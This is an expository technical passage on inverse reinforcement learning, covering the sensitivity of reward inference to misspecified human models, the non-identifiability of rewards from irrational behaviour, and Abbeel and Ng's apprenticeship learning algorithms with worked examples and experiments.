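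*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) describes a similar case in a gridworld. A person who looks at most four steps ahead goes to a nearby reward because a larger one is out of view. A learner that assumes a Boltzmann expert concludes that the nearby reward can't be much smaller than the distant one. In the paper's simulations of random MDPs and a driving task, wrongly assuming a Boltzmann expert harmed inference far more than the kind of irrationality did when the learner had the right model. Some kinds of irrationality made the reward easier to infer.

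### Which errors are harmless

Skalse and Abate define robustness in terms of two behavioural models, the model f that the learner assumes and the model g that really produces the behaviour. If the true reward is R*, the learner observes the policy g(R*). With unlimited data it settles on some reward R_h for which f(R_h) = g(R*). The assumed model f is robust to misspecification with g if four conditions hold:

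1. Whenever f(R₁) = g(R₂), the rewards R₁ and R₂ are equivalent.
2. Whenever f(R₁) = f(R₂), the rewards R₁ and R₂ are equivalent.
3. Every policy that g can produce is one that f can also produce.
4. f and g are different.

The first condition means that the learner infers a reward equivalent to the true one despite its wrong model. The second requires the same when the model is right, which excludes cases where two flaws cancel. The third ensures that the learner never observes behaviour that is impossible under its model. Skalse and Abate use two definitions of equivalent rewards, those that have the same optimal policies and those that rank all policies the same way. The table gives their results for a learner that knows the discount factor and the transition probabilities.

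| Assumed expert | Errors that preserve the optimal policies | Errors that preserve the ranking of all policies |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann | Any, if the real expert takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | A wrong α |
| Maximum causal entropy | A wrong weight on unpredictability, and others with no simple description | A wrong weight on unpredictability |

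A wrong α is harmless because it only rescales the reward. If a Boltzmann expert has α = 5 and two actions differ in value by 0.1, a learner that assumes α = 10 infers a difference of 0.05. The learner halves every other difference too, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

The Boltzmann model also tolerates much larger errors if only the optimal policies matter. This explains why the learner in the first example still chose correctly in the original environment. Strictly, the theorem doesn't cover an expert that never takes a2, but Skalse and Abate expect most sensible algorithms to treat an action they never see as rare, as the learner did in that example. This tolerance ends when the expert usually takes the wrong action, as it does if it mistakenly believes that a2 always leads to B, and many human biases are systematic in this way.

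None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities, even by the weaker standard. The proof covers any behavioural model in which potential shaping, or moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action, leaves the expert's behaviour unchanged. There are exceptions when the learner knows more about the reward. For instance, if only one transition carries any reward, the discount factor doesn't affect which policies are optimal, so a wrong value may do no harm.

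### How far a small error can spread

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, prove that a nearly correct discount factor does not guarantee nearly correct optimal policies. In 2022 they had presumed that it would, but left the question for later work. In the 2024 paper, they replace the yes-or-no test of equivalence with a distance between rewards. To compute it, they remove the effects of shaping and of moving reward between outcomes, rescale both rewards to the same length and take half the Euclidean distance between them. This distance is 0 if the rewards rank all policies alike and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. Two unrelated rewards are typically about 0.5 apart.

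By this measure, any error in the discount factor, however small, can leave the learned reward at least 0.5 away from the true one, provided that actions affect transitions. The same holds for any error in the transition probabilities.

The three-room example shows how this can happen. Suppose the expert's γ is 0.5 and the learner assumes 0.51. Take the true reward and add a payment of 51 for entering room B, followed by a charge of 49 for every step spent there. With γ = 0.51, the later charges are worth

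49 × (0.51 + 0.51² + …) = 51,

which exactly cancels the payment. The altered reward therefore explains the choice of a1 as well as the true reward does. With γ = 0.5, the charges are worth only 49, so going to B gains 2. Action a2 is now worth 0.5 + ½ × 2 = 1.5, and a planner that uses the expert's real discount factor takes it instead of a1.

The addition is potential shaping with the wrong γ. In general, shaping with a factor γ₁ and planning with γ₂ leaves a remainder of

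(γ₁ − γ₂) × [Φ(x₁) + γ₂Φ(x₂) + γ₂²Φ(x₃) + …],

apart from the constant −Φ(x₀). A large enough potential can make up for any difference between the factors, however small. Wrong transition probabilities have a similar effect. If the learner believes that a2 leads to B with probability 0.51, it can lower B by 49 and raise C by 51 without changing its estimate of a2. At the real probability of ½, the change adds 1 to the value of a2.

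Rewards like these look contrived, but a designer can't exclude them just by capping the size of the rewards, because the true rewards may be small compared with the cap. Skalse and Abate suggest restricting the candidate rewards so that no such pairs remain, but this only helps if the true reward is still a candidate.

They also consider small errors in the observed policy, which are unavoidable when the learner estimates the policy from a sample. For any model in which behaviour varies continuously with the reward, including the Boltzmann model, they prove that two rewards can rank policies in nearly opposite orders and still produce almost the same behaviour. For example, with α = 5, the rewards (0.001, 0, 0) and (−0.001, 0, 0) lead a Boltzmann expert to take a1 about 50.1% and 49.9% of the time. Mistaking one for the other reverses the learned reward. But this expert is nearly indifferent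 between the actions, since the wrong one lowers its reward by only 0.001. The distance does not reflect how small this loss is because it rescales both rewards first.

These results all concern the worst case, where a single bad pair of rewards is enough to rule out a guarantee. They don't show how often a learner would settle on such a reward in practice.

### Sensitivity to the human model in practice

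Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked whether improving the model of the human reliably improves the inferred reward. The reward has parameters θ, and the learner picks the θ that makes the recorded actions most likely under its model of the human. They measure the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when the model gives every action its true probability, and the reward's error by the squared distance between the inferred and true θ.

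Their worst-case theorem applies to any MDP with continuous actions and any set of demonstrations. It shows that a human can behave arbitrarily closely to the learner's model, and have the recorded actions as their most likely ones, while the reward error still exceeds half the largest possible value. In their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and θ determines which numbers earn the most reward. The learner sees one choice, 0.9. The person follows the learner's model, except that when θ is almost 0, they are a billion times as likely as the model predicts to pick a number in a tiny interval around 0.9. If the interval is narrow enough, the person still almost never picks a number in it, so the model is nearly perfect. Yet when the learner sees 0.9, it infers a high θ even if the true θ is almost 0.

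This construction depends on the human deviating at exactly the recorded actions, which Hong and colleagues consider unlikely in practice. They also prove that, under a condition called strong log-concavity, the expected reward error is at most 2/c times the average KL divergence, where c measures how strongly the condition holds. Roughly, the condition means that once raising a reward parameter has made an action less attractive, raising it further never makes that action more attractive. They give a simple navigation problem where the condition fails.

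They also bound the divergence itself for particular biases. If the human's discount factor is γ* and the learner assumes γ̃, the divergence is at most

2kR_max |γ̃ − γ*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*)),

where k is the number of actions and R_max is the largest reward. A similar bound applies to wrong beliefs about transitions. Both shrink in proportion to the error, but they can be very loose. For the choice between X and Y, with two actions and a largest reward of 3, the formula gives 96. If both the expert and the learner's model are Boltzmann with α = 1, the actual divergence at that choice is about 0.24.

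The first experiments used three gridworlds where the unknown θ was the reward at a goal. The simulated humans either underestimated the chance of slipping in an unintended direction or discounted the future too heavily. Later experiments used the game Lunar Lander, where θ was the position of the landing pad, with simulated pilots who misjudged the engines or were still learning to fly. In both settings, small errors in the human model led to small errors in the inferred reward.

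Hong and colleagues collected flights from ten people, who often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways. They trained a policy to imitate these flights and treated it as the true human policy. As they moved the learner's model from near-optimal play towards this policy, the error in the inferred position fell. This is encouraging, but it tests only one way of correcting the model, and a real designer wouldn't know which changes would correct it.

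Skalse and Abate object that the study measures distance between reward parameters, which is a poor guide to behaviour, assumes that a single reward fits the data best, and leaves open whether log-concavity usually holds. These choices help explain why the two groups reached such different conclusions. Each experiment had only one unknown number, so the learner couldn't add large rewards and penalties that cancel under its model. The example with X and Y is similar, since only the ratio of the rewards matters. A learner that assumes γ = 0.51 instead of 0.5 concludes that y ≤ 3.84x instead of y ≤ 4x, which still allows the true ratio of 3. It excludes that ratio only if it assumes a γ above about 0.58. If the designer knows the form of the reward, small errors in the model of the expert may well be tolerable, but a wrong assumption about that form can itself exclude the true reward.

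### Separating a reward from irrationality

A learner might try to infer both the expert's reward and the expert's irrationality. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) argues that behaviour alone can't determine both, even if the learner prefers simple explanations. The paper describes an agent by a reward R and a planner p, which turns any reward into a policy. The pair explains an observed policy π if p(R) = π.

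Every reward belongs to some planner-reward pair that explains the expert's policy π, because the planner could be one that produces π whatever the reward. Behaviour therefore gives no information about the reward without assumptions about the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann add that whatever policy an assistant then follows, its regret under some possible reward is at least half the maximum possible.

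Watching the expert in more environments doesn't help, because an expert with the rewards (0.6, 1, 0) that always takes the best action behaves exactly like one with the rewards (−0.6, −1, 0) that always takes the worst. In the three-room example, both take a1 but switch to a2 if the environment changes so that a2 always leads to B.

The usual way to choose among explanations that fit equally well is to take the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. Any pair that explains π also provides a short recipe for computing π: apply the planner to the reward. So no pair can be much simpler than π itself. But several absurd pairs are almost as simple as π:

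- a planner that always produces π, with a reward of zero everywhere
- a planner that maximises only the immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for doing whatever π does
- a planner that minimises the immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for doing whatever π does

They argue that a realistic account of a person would be longer because it must specify how strong each bias is and when it applies. They support this with evidence that people disagree about what counts as rational, but it remains a conjecture because nobody has formally defined a realistic account. The problem of opposite rewards doesn't depend on this conjecture. Reversing both the planner and the reward in a realistic pair adds almost nothing to its length, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish what a person wants from the opposite.

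One reply is to measure simplicity by running time as well as program length, which might penalise the second and third pairs because they call π repeatedly. Armstrong and Mindermann answer that a slightly different program avoids the repetition. Another proposal requires the planner and the reward to be about equally complex. This excludes all three pairs, but a hybrid that uses one pair in some states and another in the rest could still meet the requirement.

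People often agree about what others want. Armstrong and Mindermann reconcile this with their argument by saying that people must share normative assumptions, which are assumptions not learned from observation alone. They suggest that examining an agent's internal decision process could also help. Suppose Alice calls a bet in poker. She may want to win Bob's money or to flatter him by losing. If she estimated her chances from the cards and called because she expected to win, she wants the money. If she judged from Bob's confidence that he had the better hand and called anyway, she wants him to win. But an observer can draw either conclusion only after working out what the parts of her decision process represent.

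Another option is to learn the expert's biases from demonstrations of several similar tasks. Hong and colleagues report that Shah and others tried this in 2019 and found it difficult without prior knowledge. The prior knowledge needed may still be modest. Assuming only that the expert does better than chance by its own standards rules out the fully reversed pair.

### Learning from several imperfect demonstrators

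Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) make an assumption of this kind in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*. They assume a known upper bound ε on how far each demonstrator's return falls short of the best possible, and don't model how the demonstrator makes mistakes. A reward is feasible if every demonstrator stays within its bound under that reward. These conditions are linear in the reward, like Ng and Russell's, and setting ε to 0 gives the condition for an optimal expert.

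When the expert took a2 by mistake, assuming optimality excluded the true reward. With a bound of ε = 0.1, the condition becomes A ≤ ½(B + C) + 0.1, which the true reward just satisfies. If the learner uses a bound of 0.05 instead, it excludes the true reward again. The method therefore relies on the bounds being large enough, which Kim and colleagues explicitly assume.

Each new demonstrator either shrinks the feasible set or leaves it unchanged. Kim and colleagues give two guarantees on how far the truly optimal policy can fall short of the best policy under any feasible reward. The shortfall is small if some mixture of the demonstrators visits each state and takes each action there almost as often as the optimal policy does, and if the average of the demonstrators' bounds, weighted as in that mixture, is also small.

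The other guarantee doesn't require any demonstrator to be nearly optimal. For every reward under which the optimal policy does badly, some demonstrator's bound must rule that reward out, and that bound must be nearly exact. Demonstrators can cover every correct action between them and still fail to meet this condition. Suppose there are two separate choices, each with a right option worth 1 and a wrong option worth 0. One demonstrator gets only the first choice right, and the other only the second. Each falls short by 1, so the bounds are 1. If the learner swaps the values, each demonstrator still falls short by 1, so the reversed reward remains feasible. With three choices and three demonstrators who each make a different single mistake, everyone would fall short by 2 under the reversed reward, so the bounds of 1 would exclude it.

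Degenerate rewards also remain feasible. To choose a single reward, Kim and colleagues maximise the difference in return between the average demonstrator and a baseline policy that they assume is much worse, such as acting at random. If the only demonstrator is the expert who takes a2, this rule favours a reward that makes a2 as good as possible compared with a1, and the agent again copies the expert's error.

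Kim and colleagues tested their method on a 20 × 20 grid with 20 portals that offer shortcuts. They measured how far the truly optimal policy fell short under the learned reward. In one test, each demonstrator knew how to use only one portal. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the shortfall fell from 0.389 to 0.043 with their method, but only from 0.564 to 0.550 with a maximum entropy method. In another test, each successive demonstrator knew more portals, and the last knew all 20. The shortfall then reached 0.002 with their method and 0.330 with the maximum entropy method. A constant reward would score a perfect 0 on this measure, so these figures are informative only because the selection rule avoids such rewards.

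They also trained a language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to score solutions to arithmetic problems that required up to five tool calls. Each of the five demonstrators could use only one tool correctly. The trained model ranked the correct solution above a nearly correct one 70% of the time on average, compared with 32% for the maximum entropy method and 50% for a constant reward.

In practice, we may not know how far each demonstrator falls short. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose bounds and tightening them while checking performance on separate data. But a bound that is too tight can exclude the true reward, just as a wrong behavioural model can.

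## Apprenticeship learning, which matches the expert without finding the reward

A learner that only has to act well can look for a policy that does about as well as the expert under every reward the expert might have, without working out which one the expert is pursuing. Abbeel and Ng built their 2004 algorithm on this idea.

Matching the expert instead of finding its reward also removes the need for a behavioural model. Abbeel and Ng suppose that the expert tries to maximise its reward, perhaps unsuccessfully, but their guarantee holds even without that assumption. If the expert makes mistakes, the learner still performs about as well as the expert, even if those mistakes lead it to a wrong reward.

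### Feature expectations

Like Ng and Russell's method for large state spaces, Abbeel and Ng's assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of k known features with unknown weights,

R(x) = w·φ(x) = w₁φ₁(x) + w₂φ₂(x) + … + w_kφ_k(x).

Each feature lies between 0 and 1 in every state. For a driver, one feature might be 1 when the car has just hit another car and 0 otherwise, and a second might be 1 when the car is in the middle lane. To keep the rewards between −1 and 1, Abbeel and Ng assume that the absolute values of the true weights add up to at most 1.

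The expected return of a policy π is then

E[R(x₀) + γR(x₁) + γ²R(x₂) + …]
= E[w·φ(x₀) + γw·φ(x₁) + γ²w·φ(x₂) + …]
= w·E[φ(x₀) + γφ(x₁) + γ²φ(x₂) + …]
= w·μ(π).

The second line substitutes the formula for the reward. The third moves w outside the expectation, which is possible because the weights are fixed. The remaining expectation is μ(π), the policy's feature expectations, a list of k numbers that are each the expected discounted total of one feature. Two policies with the same feature expectations have the same expected return under every reward of this form.

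Now let μ_E be the expert's feature expectations, and suppose the learner has found a policy π for which ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖₂ ≤ ε, where ‖·‖₂ is the ordinary length of a vector. For any admissible weights w,

|w·μ(π) − w·μ_E| = |w·(μ(π) − μ_E)|
≤ ‖w‖₂ × ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖₂
≤ 1 × ε.

The first inequality is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which bounds a dot product by the product of the two vectors' lengths. The last step holds because a vector's length is at most the sum of the absolute values of its entries, and for w that sum is at most 1. The argument works for every admissible w, including the expert's weights, whatever they are, so the policy's return is within ε of the expert's.

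If w can be any vector of length 1, the bound can't be improved, because one such w points along the difference μ(π) − μ_E. Under the reward it defines, the gap in return equals the distance between μ(π) and μ_E. *Model-Free Imitation Learning with Policy Optimization* (2016) accordingly describes feature matching as minimising the worst-case gap over all linear rewards.

### Two algorithms for matching the expert

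It remains to find a policy with the right feature expectations. Abbeel and Ng assume that the learner knows the transition probabilities, or has a simulator, and can plan with any reward it is given. Their max-margin algorithm works as follows:

1. Start a list with one random policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights w, of length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy on the list by the largest possible margin t.
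3. If t ≤ ε, stop.
4. Plan with the reward w·φ, add the resulting policy to the list, and return to step 2.

Step 2, the IRL step, resembles Ng and Russell's procedure for recorded trajectories, except that the limit on the length of w turns the linear program into a quadratic one. It is also the calculation used in a support vector machine, a standard type of classifier, to separate two sets of points. Here one set is μ_E and the other is the feature expectations of the listed policies.

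When the algorithm stops, there is no admissible reward under which the expert beats every policy on the list by more than ε. So some policy on the list comes within ε of the expert under the true reward, but the learner can't tell which one. Abbeel and Ng suggest that the designer examine the policies and pick a good one. Alternatively, the learner can mix them. It finds the weighted average of the policies' feature expectations closest to μ_E, which is always within ε of μ_E. At the start of each run, the agent draws one policy, using the weights as probabilities, and follows it to the end. The mixture's feature expectations are exactly the weighted average, and a mixture of at most k + 1 policies is always enough.

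Instead of picking a new policy for every run, an agent can get the same result from a single policy that randomises within each state. *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe* (Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues, 2019) uses a formula from Syed, Bowling and Schapire, in which the single policy chooses each action in a state in proportion to the expected discounted number of times the mixture of policies takes that action there.

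The projection algorithm avoids the quadratic program. It keeps track of a single point μ̄, the feature expectations of the current mixture, and repeats three steps until μ̄ is within ε of μ_E:

1. Set w = μ_E − μ̄.
2. Plan with the reward w·φ and compute the new policy's feature expectations.
3. Move μ̄ along the straight line towards them, to the point on that line closest to μ_E.

The weights therefore reward whatever the expert collects more of than the current mixture does, and penalise whatever it collects less of.

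### An expert that sometimes errs

In the three-room example with one feature per room, μ(a1) = (1, 0, 0) and μ(a2) = (0, 0.5, 0.5).

Suppose the expert takes a1 80% of the time and a2 the rest. Its feature expectations are

μ_E = 0.8 × (1, 0, 0) + 0.2 × (0, 0.5, 0.5) = (0.8, 0.1, 0.1).

If the projection algorithm starts from a2, its first weights are

w = (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) − (0, 0.5, 0.5) = (0.8, −0.4, −0.4).

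Under these weights a1 is worth 0.8 and a2 is worth −0.4, so planning gives a1. The line from (0, 0.5, 0.5) to (1, 0, 0) passes through μ_E four-fifths of the way along, so the algorithm puts 80% of the mixture on a1, leaves 20% on a2, and stops. The match is perfect. (Strictly, the true weights of 0.6, 1 and 0 add up to more than 1, so the designer should first divide them by 1.6. This makes no difference when the match is exact.)

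The mixture's return is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.58, the same as the expert's, while an agent that always took a1 would get 0.6. The algorithm reproduces the expert's mistakes at the same rate as the expert. A designer who knew what the expert wanted could pick a1 from the list, which contains a1 and a2, but the demonstrations alone don't show which action is the mistake.

The weights, however, depend on an arbitrary starting point. If the algorithm starts from a1 instead of a2, its first weights are (−0.2, 0.1, 0.1), which point in exactly the opposite direction. Planning then gives a2, and the algorithm arrives at the same 80/20 mixture. The same demonstrations and final policy can therefore accompany either a reward that favours room A or one that penalises it.

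The max-margin algorithm also ends with uninformative weights. Once both actions are on the list, it needs a reward under which the expert beats both. No such reward exists, because the expert's return always lies between theirs. The best margin is 0, which the algorithm can reach with w = 0 or with any reward that makes the two actions tie. The true reward is not among these solutions because it doesn't make them tie. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, warn of such trivial solutions when the expert is suboptimal. They recommend maximum margin planning, a 2006 method that requires a larger margin over policies less like the expert's and allows violations with a penalty. In the three-room example, this method returns (0.4, −0.2, −0.2) if the penalty is high enough and the required margin is the probability that the two policies disagree. These weights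 clearly favour a1, but they still give the expert's favourite room a negative weight.

If a2 then changes so that it always leads to B, these results don't help much. A planner that uses (0.8, −0.4, −0.4) takes a1 and gets 0.6, although a2 would have given it 1. An agent that keeps the 80/20 policy gets 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.68. An agent that matches the old feature expectations as closely as the new environment permits takes a1 85% of the time and gets 0.66.

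### How many rounds and how many demonstrations

Abbeel and Ng prove two theorems. The first says that, if the learner knows μ_E exactly, both algorithms stop after at most

O(k/((1 − γ)²ε²) × log(k/((1 − γ)ε)))

rounds, where O means "up to a constant factor".

The proof bounds how much each round shrinks the distance between μ̄ and μ_E. The new policy is the best one under w = μ_E − μ̄, so under w it scores at least as well as the expert. The line from μ̄ to the new policy's feature expectations therefore runs partly in the expert's direction, and the closest point on it is nearer to μ_E than μ̄ was. While the distance is still above ε, each round multiplies it by at most √(k/(k + (1 − γ)²ε²)). With k = 10, γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, this factor is about 0.9995. The starting distance is at most √k/(1 − γ), or about 32, so the distance falls to ε within roughly 6,900 rounds.

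Real runs need far fewer, and later work has tightened the theory. Zahavy and colleagues show that the projection algorithm is essentially the Frank–Wolfe method, a 1956 technique for minimising a convex function over a convex set. Here the function is the squared distance to μ_E, and the set contains all achievable feature expectations. This set can have as many corners as there are deterministic policies, far too many to list, but the Frank–Wolfe method only needs the corner furthest in a given direction, which planning finds.

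Known results about the method remove the logarithm from Abbeel and Ng's bound. Zahavy and colleagues then add "away steps", which take weight off policies that entered the mixture early and turned out not to help. With them, the number of rounds grows with log(1/ε) instead of 1/ε², so halving the error adds a fixed number of rounds instead of quadrupling the total. That fixed number depends on the shape of the set, though, and they don't bound it in terms of the MDP. In their tests on a 5 × 5 grid and a driving simulator, the version with away steps clearly converged faster.

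The second theorem concerns demonstrations. In practice, the learner has to estimate μ_E by averaging over m recorded trajectories. Abbeel and Ng show that

m ≥ (2k/(ε(1 − γ))²) × log(2k/δ)

trajectories are enough for the learned policy to come within ε of the expert with probability at least 1 − δ. They allow half of ε for the estimate and half for the algorithm. Each feature's discounted total lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), so Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expected value, limits the error in each feature. Adding up the chances of failure over all k features gives the factor 2k inside the logarithm. The factor k outside it appears because k small errors can combine into a vector up to √k times as long as each of them.

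For k = 10, γ = 0.9, ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 2,000 × log(400), or about 12,000 trajectories. That many are enough to learn a policy whose return is within 1 of the expert's, where the largest possible return is 10. The driving test below used one trajectory.

The formula doesn't include the number of states or the complexity of the expert's policy. Kathy Ge's lecture slides on Abbeel and Ng present this as the main argument for using a reward, since a good policy for driving or flying is typically very complex, while the reward behind it is often simple. But the designer still has to keep the list of features short. On a grid of 128 × 128 squares, with γ = 0.99 and the same allowed error of a tenth of the full range, the bound is about 100,000 trajectories if there are 64 features, one for each block of squares. With one feature per square, it is about 44 million.

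### The gridworld experiment

Abbeel and Ng tested the algorithms on a grid of this size, divided into 64 regions of 16 × 16 squares, with one feature per region. Each region has a 10% chance of having a reward, which is the same in all its squares. The agent moves in the four compass directions, but each move has a 30% chance of failing and going in a random direction. The expert follows the optimal policy.

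With μ_E known exactly, both algorithms came close to the expert within 30 rounds, the projection algorithm slightly faster. Abbeel and Ng then estimated μ_E from different numbers of sampled trajectories and compared the algorithm with three ways of copying the expert directly:

- Repeat the expert's action in any state where the data contain one, and act at random elsewhere.
- In each region, choose actions at random with the frequencies the expert showed there.
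- In each region, always take the expert's most common action.

Apprenticeship learning approached the expert's performance after a few trajectories, far fewer than the other methods needed. The two region-based methods never reached that level, because a good policy needs different actions within the same region. When Abbeel and Ng specified which regions had rewards, but not how large the rewards were, the algorithm needed even fewer trajectories.

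The comparison favours apprenticeship learning in two ways. It could plan with the exact transition probabilities, which the copying methods didn't use. Its score was also the value of the best policy on its list, and a learner without access to the true reward couldn't have identified that policy. But the result supports the theory's main practical claim, that a few numbers about the expert's behaviour can be enough to reproduce its performance across thousands of states.

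### Five driving styles

The second experiment used a simulated motorway. The learner's car could drive in any of three lanes or off the road on either side. It travelled at a fixed 25 metres per second, faster than all the other cars, so it sometimes had to leave the road to avoid a crash. Of the 15 features, five recorded which lane the car was in, or which side it was on if it was off the road, and ten recorded the distance to the nearest car in its lane.

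One of the researchers drove for two minutes in each of five styles, which gave 1,200 samples per style. The algorithm ran for 30 rounds, and Abbeel and Ng then inspected the resulting policies and picked one. In the "nice" style, the driver avoids collisions above all, then prefers the right lane, the middle lane, the left lane and off-road, in that order. In the "nasty" style, the driver hits as many cars as possible. In the third style, the driver keeps to the right lane but leaves the road to avoid cars. In the fourth, the driver stays off the road on the right but comes back to hit cars, and in the fifth, the driver stays in the middle lane regardless of traffic.

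Abbeel and Ng judged that the learned policy reproduced the style in every case. The nice driver spent 59.8% of the time in the right lane and never hit anyone, and the learned policy spent 60.4% there and was in a collision 0.01% of the time. The match was looser for the nasty driver, who was in the middle lane 47% of the time, compared with 32% for the learned policy. Nobody had written down a true reward for any of the styles, so regret couldn't be measured. The people who chose the policies also knew which style they were looking for, information the algorithm didn't have.

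These are some of the weights behind the chosen policies:

| Style | Collision | Off-road left | Left lane | Middle lane | Right lane | Off-road right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice | −0.0767 | −0.0439 | 0.0077 | 0.0078 | 0.0318 | −0.0035 |
| Nasty | 0.2340 | −0.1098 | 0.0092 | 0.0487 | 0.0576 | −0.0056 |
| Right lane, nice | −0.1056 | −0.0051 | −0.0573 | −0.0386 | 0.0929 | 0.0081 |
| Right lane, nasty | 0.1079 | −0.0001 | −0.0487 | −0.0666 | 0.0590 | 0.0564 |
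| Middle lane | 0.0094 | −0.0108 | −0.2765 | 0.8126 | −0.5099 | −0.0154 |

Abbeel and Ng state that their theory guarantees nothing about these weights, but note that the weights generally make intuitive sense. The nice driver's weights penalise collisions and favour the right lane, and the nasty driver's weights reward collisions.

Some of the other weights make less sense. The nice driver was supposed to prefer the middle lane to the left one, but the weights for the two lanes are almost the same. In the middle-lane style, the right lane has a weight of −0.51, while driving off the road on either side has a weight of about −0.01. If roadworks closed the middle lane, a planner with these weights would, other things being equal, drive off the road rather than use the right lane. The demonstration doesn't support this preference, since the driver never left the middle lane.

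This pattern follows from how the algorithm sets the weights. In both versions, the weights point from the feature expectations of some mixture of the learner's earlier policies towards the expert's. A feature the expert never collects therefore gets a zero or negative weight, whose size depends on how much of that feature the learner's earlier policies collected. In the table, every weight on a situation the driver never entered is negative. In the three-room example, an expert that always takes a1 never enters room B, so B can't get a positive weight, just as it couldn't in Ng and Russell's program.

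### The reward as a classifier

In *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano interprets the algorithm in a way that fits these weights well. He describes it as a contest among three characters. Hugh is the human expert. Eva looks for a rule that distinguishes Hugh's behaviour from everything the learner has tried so far. Arthur, the planner, then looks for behaviour that Eva's rule would classify as Hugh's. Abbeel and Ng call Eva's rule a reward function. Christiano considers that name reasonable, as he does "classifier", which he prefers. A good classifier picks out whatever currently distinguishes Hugh from Arthur, which need not be anything Hugh cares about.

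This causes trouble when Arthur can't do everything Hugh does. Christiano imagines a video game in which Hugh sometimes collects a star, a skill Arthur can't master. Eva may then adopt the rule that anyone who collects a star is human. If Arthur is trained on this rule, it chases stars and scores few points, even if it could have scored as well as Hugh by ignoring them.

Suppose the human collects 1 star per game and scores 0.8. The learner can play for points, which gives no stars and a score of 0.8, or chase stars, which gives 0.3 stars and a score of 0.1. The mixture closest to the human's (1, 0.8) chases stars about 52% of the time and averages a score of 0.44. If only the score matters, the learner has given up almost half of it to match the human slightly more closely. This doesn't violate Abbeel and Ng's guarantee, which requires a policy whose feature expectations are close to the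 expert's, because no such policy exists here.

Christiano proposes that the human change the demonstration. After looking at Eva's rule, or just noticing what lets her identify him, Hugh stops collecting stars and scores as well as he can without them. The learner can match this new demonstration exactly. If the rule uses linear weights, Hugh may be able to read it from the coefficients, but in harder problems people may find it difficult to act in ways that a machine can copy.

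He concludes that the algorithm directly imitates the expert, so it never performs better and copies every quirk that shows up in the features. This is true of the mixture, as the 80/20 policy illustrates, though a designer who inspects the list can sometimes find a better policy on it. Christiano thinks imitation can still go beyond human ability, since the people giving the demonstrations can use AI systems themselves. He thinks the main problem is that imitating someone is often harder than reaching the same goal in another way.

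### New environments

Abbeel and Ng's guarantee compares the learner with the expert in the same environment. Feature expectations depend on the transition probabilities, so if those change, the old μ_E may be impossible to match or no longer worth matching, as happened when a2 became a sure route to B. The same difficulty arises if the learner has a different body. Gammelli and colleagues note that a policy that is optimal for the expert may not be optimal for a robot with other dynamics or capabilities. No guarantee covers the weights, although carrying them over instead of the policy is the natural response. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that matching feature expectations is enough for imitation but doesn't identify the weights.

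Engineers have reused learned weights in new settings anyway, with some success. Ge's slides describe two later projects by Abbeel, Ng and others. In one, a person demonstrated driving through a car park, and the algorithm learned weights for features such as path curvature and distance to obstacles. The car then used these weights to plan a route through a different car park. In the other, a four-legged robot learned weights for 25 terrain features from about 20 labelled footsteps and one labelled body path across a simple board. It then used them to cross stairs and much rougher ground.

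These projects differ from the three-room example in two ways that probably matter. Each footstep is a choice among many footholds, so even a short path includes dozens of trade-offs, each of which narrows the possible weights. The three-room example has only one choice between two actions, which gives no information about the difference between B and C. Features such as the distance to an obstacle also keep their meaning in a new place. But a designer can't always tell in advance which kind of problem a new task is, and the algorithm doesn't detect it.

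### The choice of features

The guarantee also requires the designer to know the right features. Abbeel and Ng show that if the true reward differs from a weighted sum of the features by at most c in any state, the extra shortfall is at most proportional to c. The constant can be large, because an error of c at every step can change a policy's return by up to c/(1 − γ), and it can raise the expert's return while lowering the learner's. With γ = 0.99, the extra shortfall could reach 200c.

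If a feature is missing altogether, a policy can match the expert perfectly and still earn nothing. Suppose the three-room example has a third action that leads straight to room C, and the only feature is whether the agent is in room B. An expert that always takes a1 never enters B, so its feature expectation is 0, the same as that of an agent that goes straight to C. If the algorithm happens to start with the policy of going to C, it stops at once and returns that policy, which earns 0 instead of 0.6.

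Irrelevant features cause problems too, so including every feature that might matter is risky, even though Abbeel and Ng point out that one feature per state and action lets the method cover every possible reward. In *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2010), Levine, Popović and Koltun trained several methods on one stretch of a simulated highway with many distracting features, then tested them on another. Abbeel and Ng's method disagreed with a law-abiding expert's choice of action 38.6% of the time, close to the 42.7% of a random baseline. Its average speed was 1.05, the same as the baseline's, while the expert's was 2.41.

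One likely reason is that the method tries to match every feature equally closely, whether or not the expert cares about it. With limited data, much of what it matches is coincidence in the demonstration. This would fit the gridworld result, where the algorithm did better when given information about which regions mattered.

Levine and colleagues' own method builds new features from the ones supplied and keeps only those that help explain the expert. It disagreed with the expert 22.9% of the time and drove at an average speed of 2.31. Selecting features seems to matter more than building them. A rival method that built new features without discarding the irrelevant ones disagreed 27.2% of the time, no better than the 27.0% of the simpler method it extended, and it slowed to a speed of about 1 after a short distance. The test suits a method that selects features, since the highway had many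 irrelevant ones, but designers who are unsure which features matter will often face the same situation.

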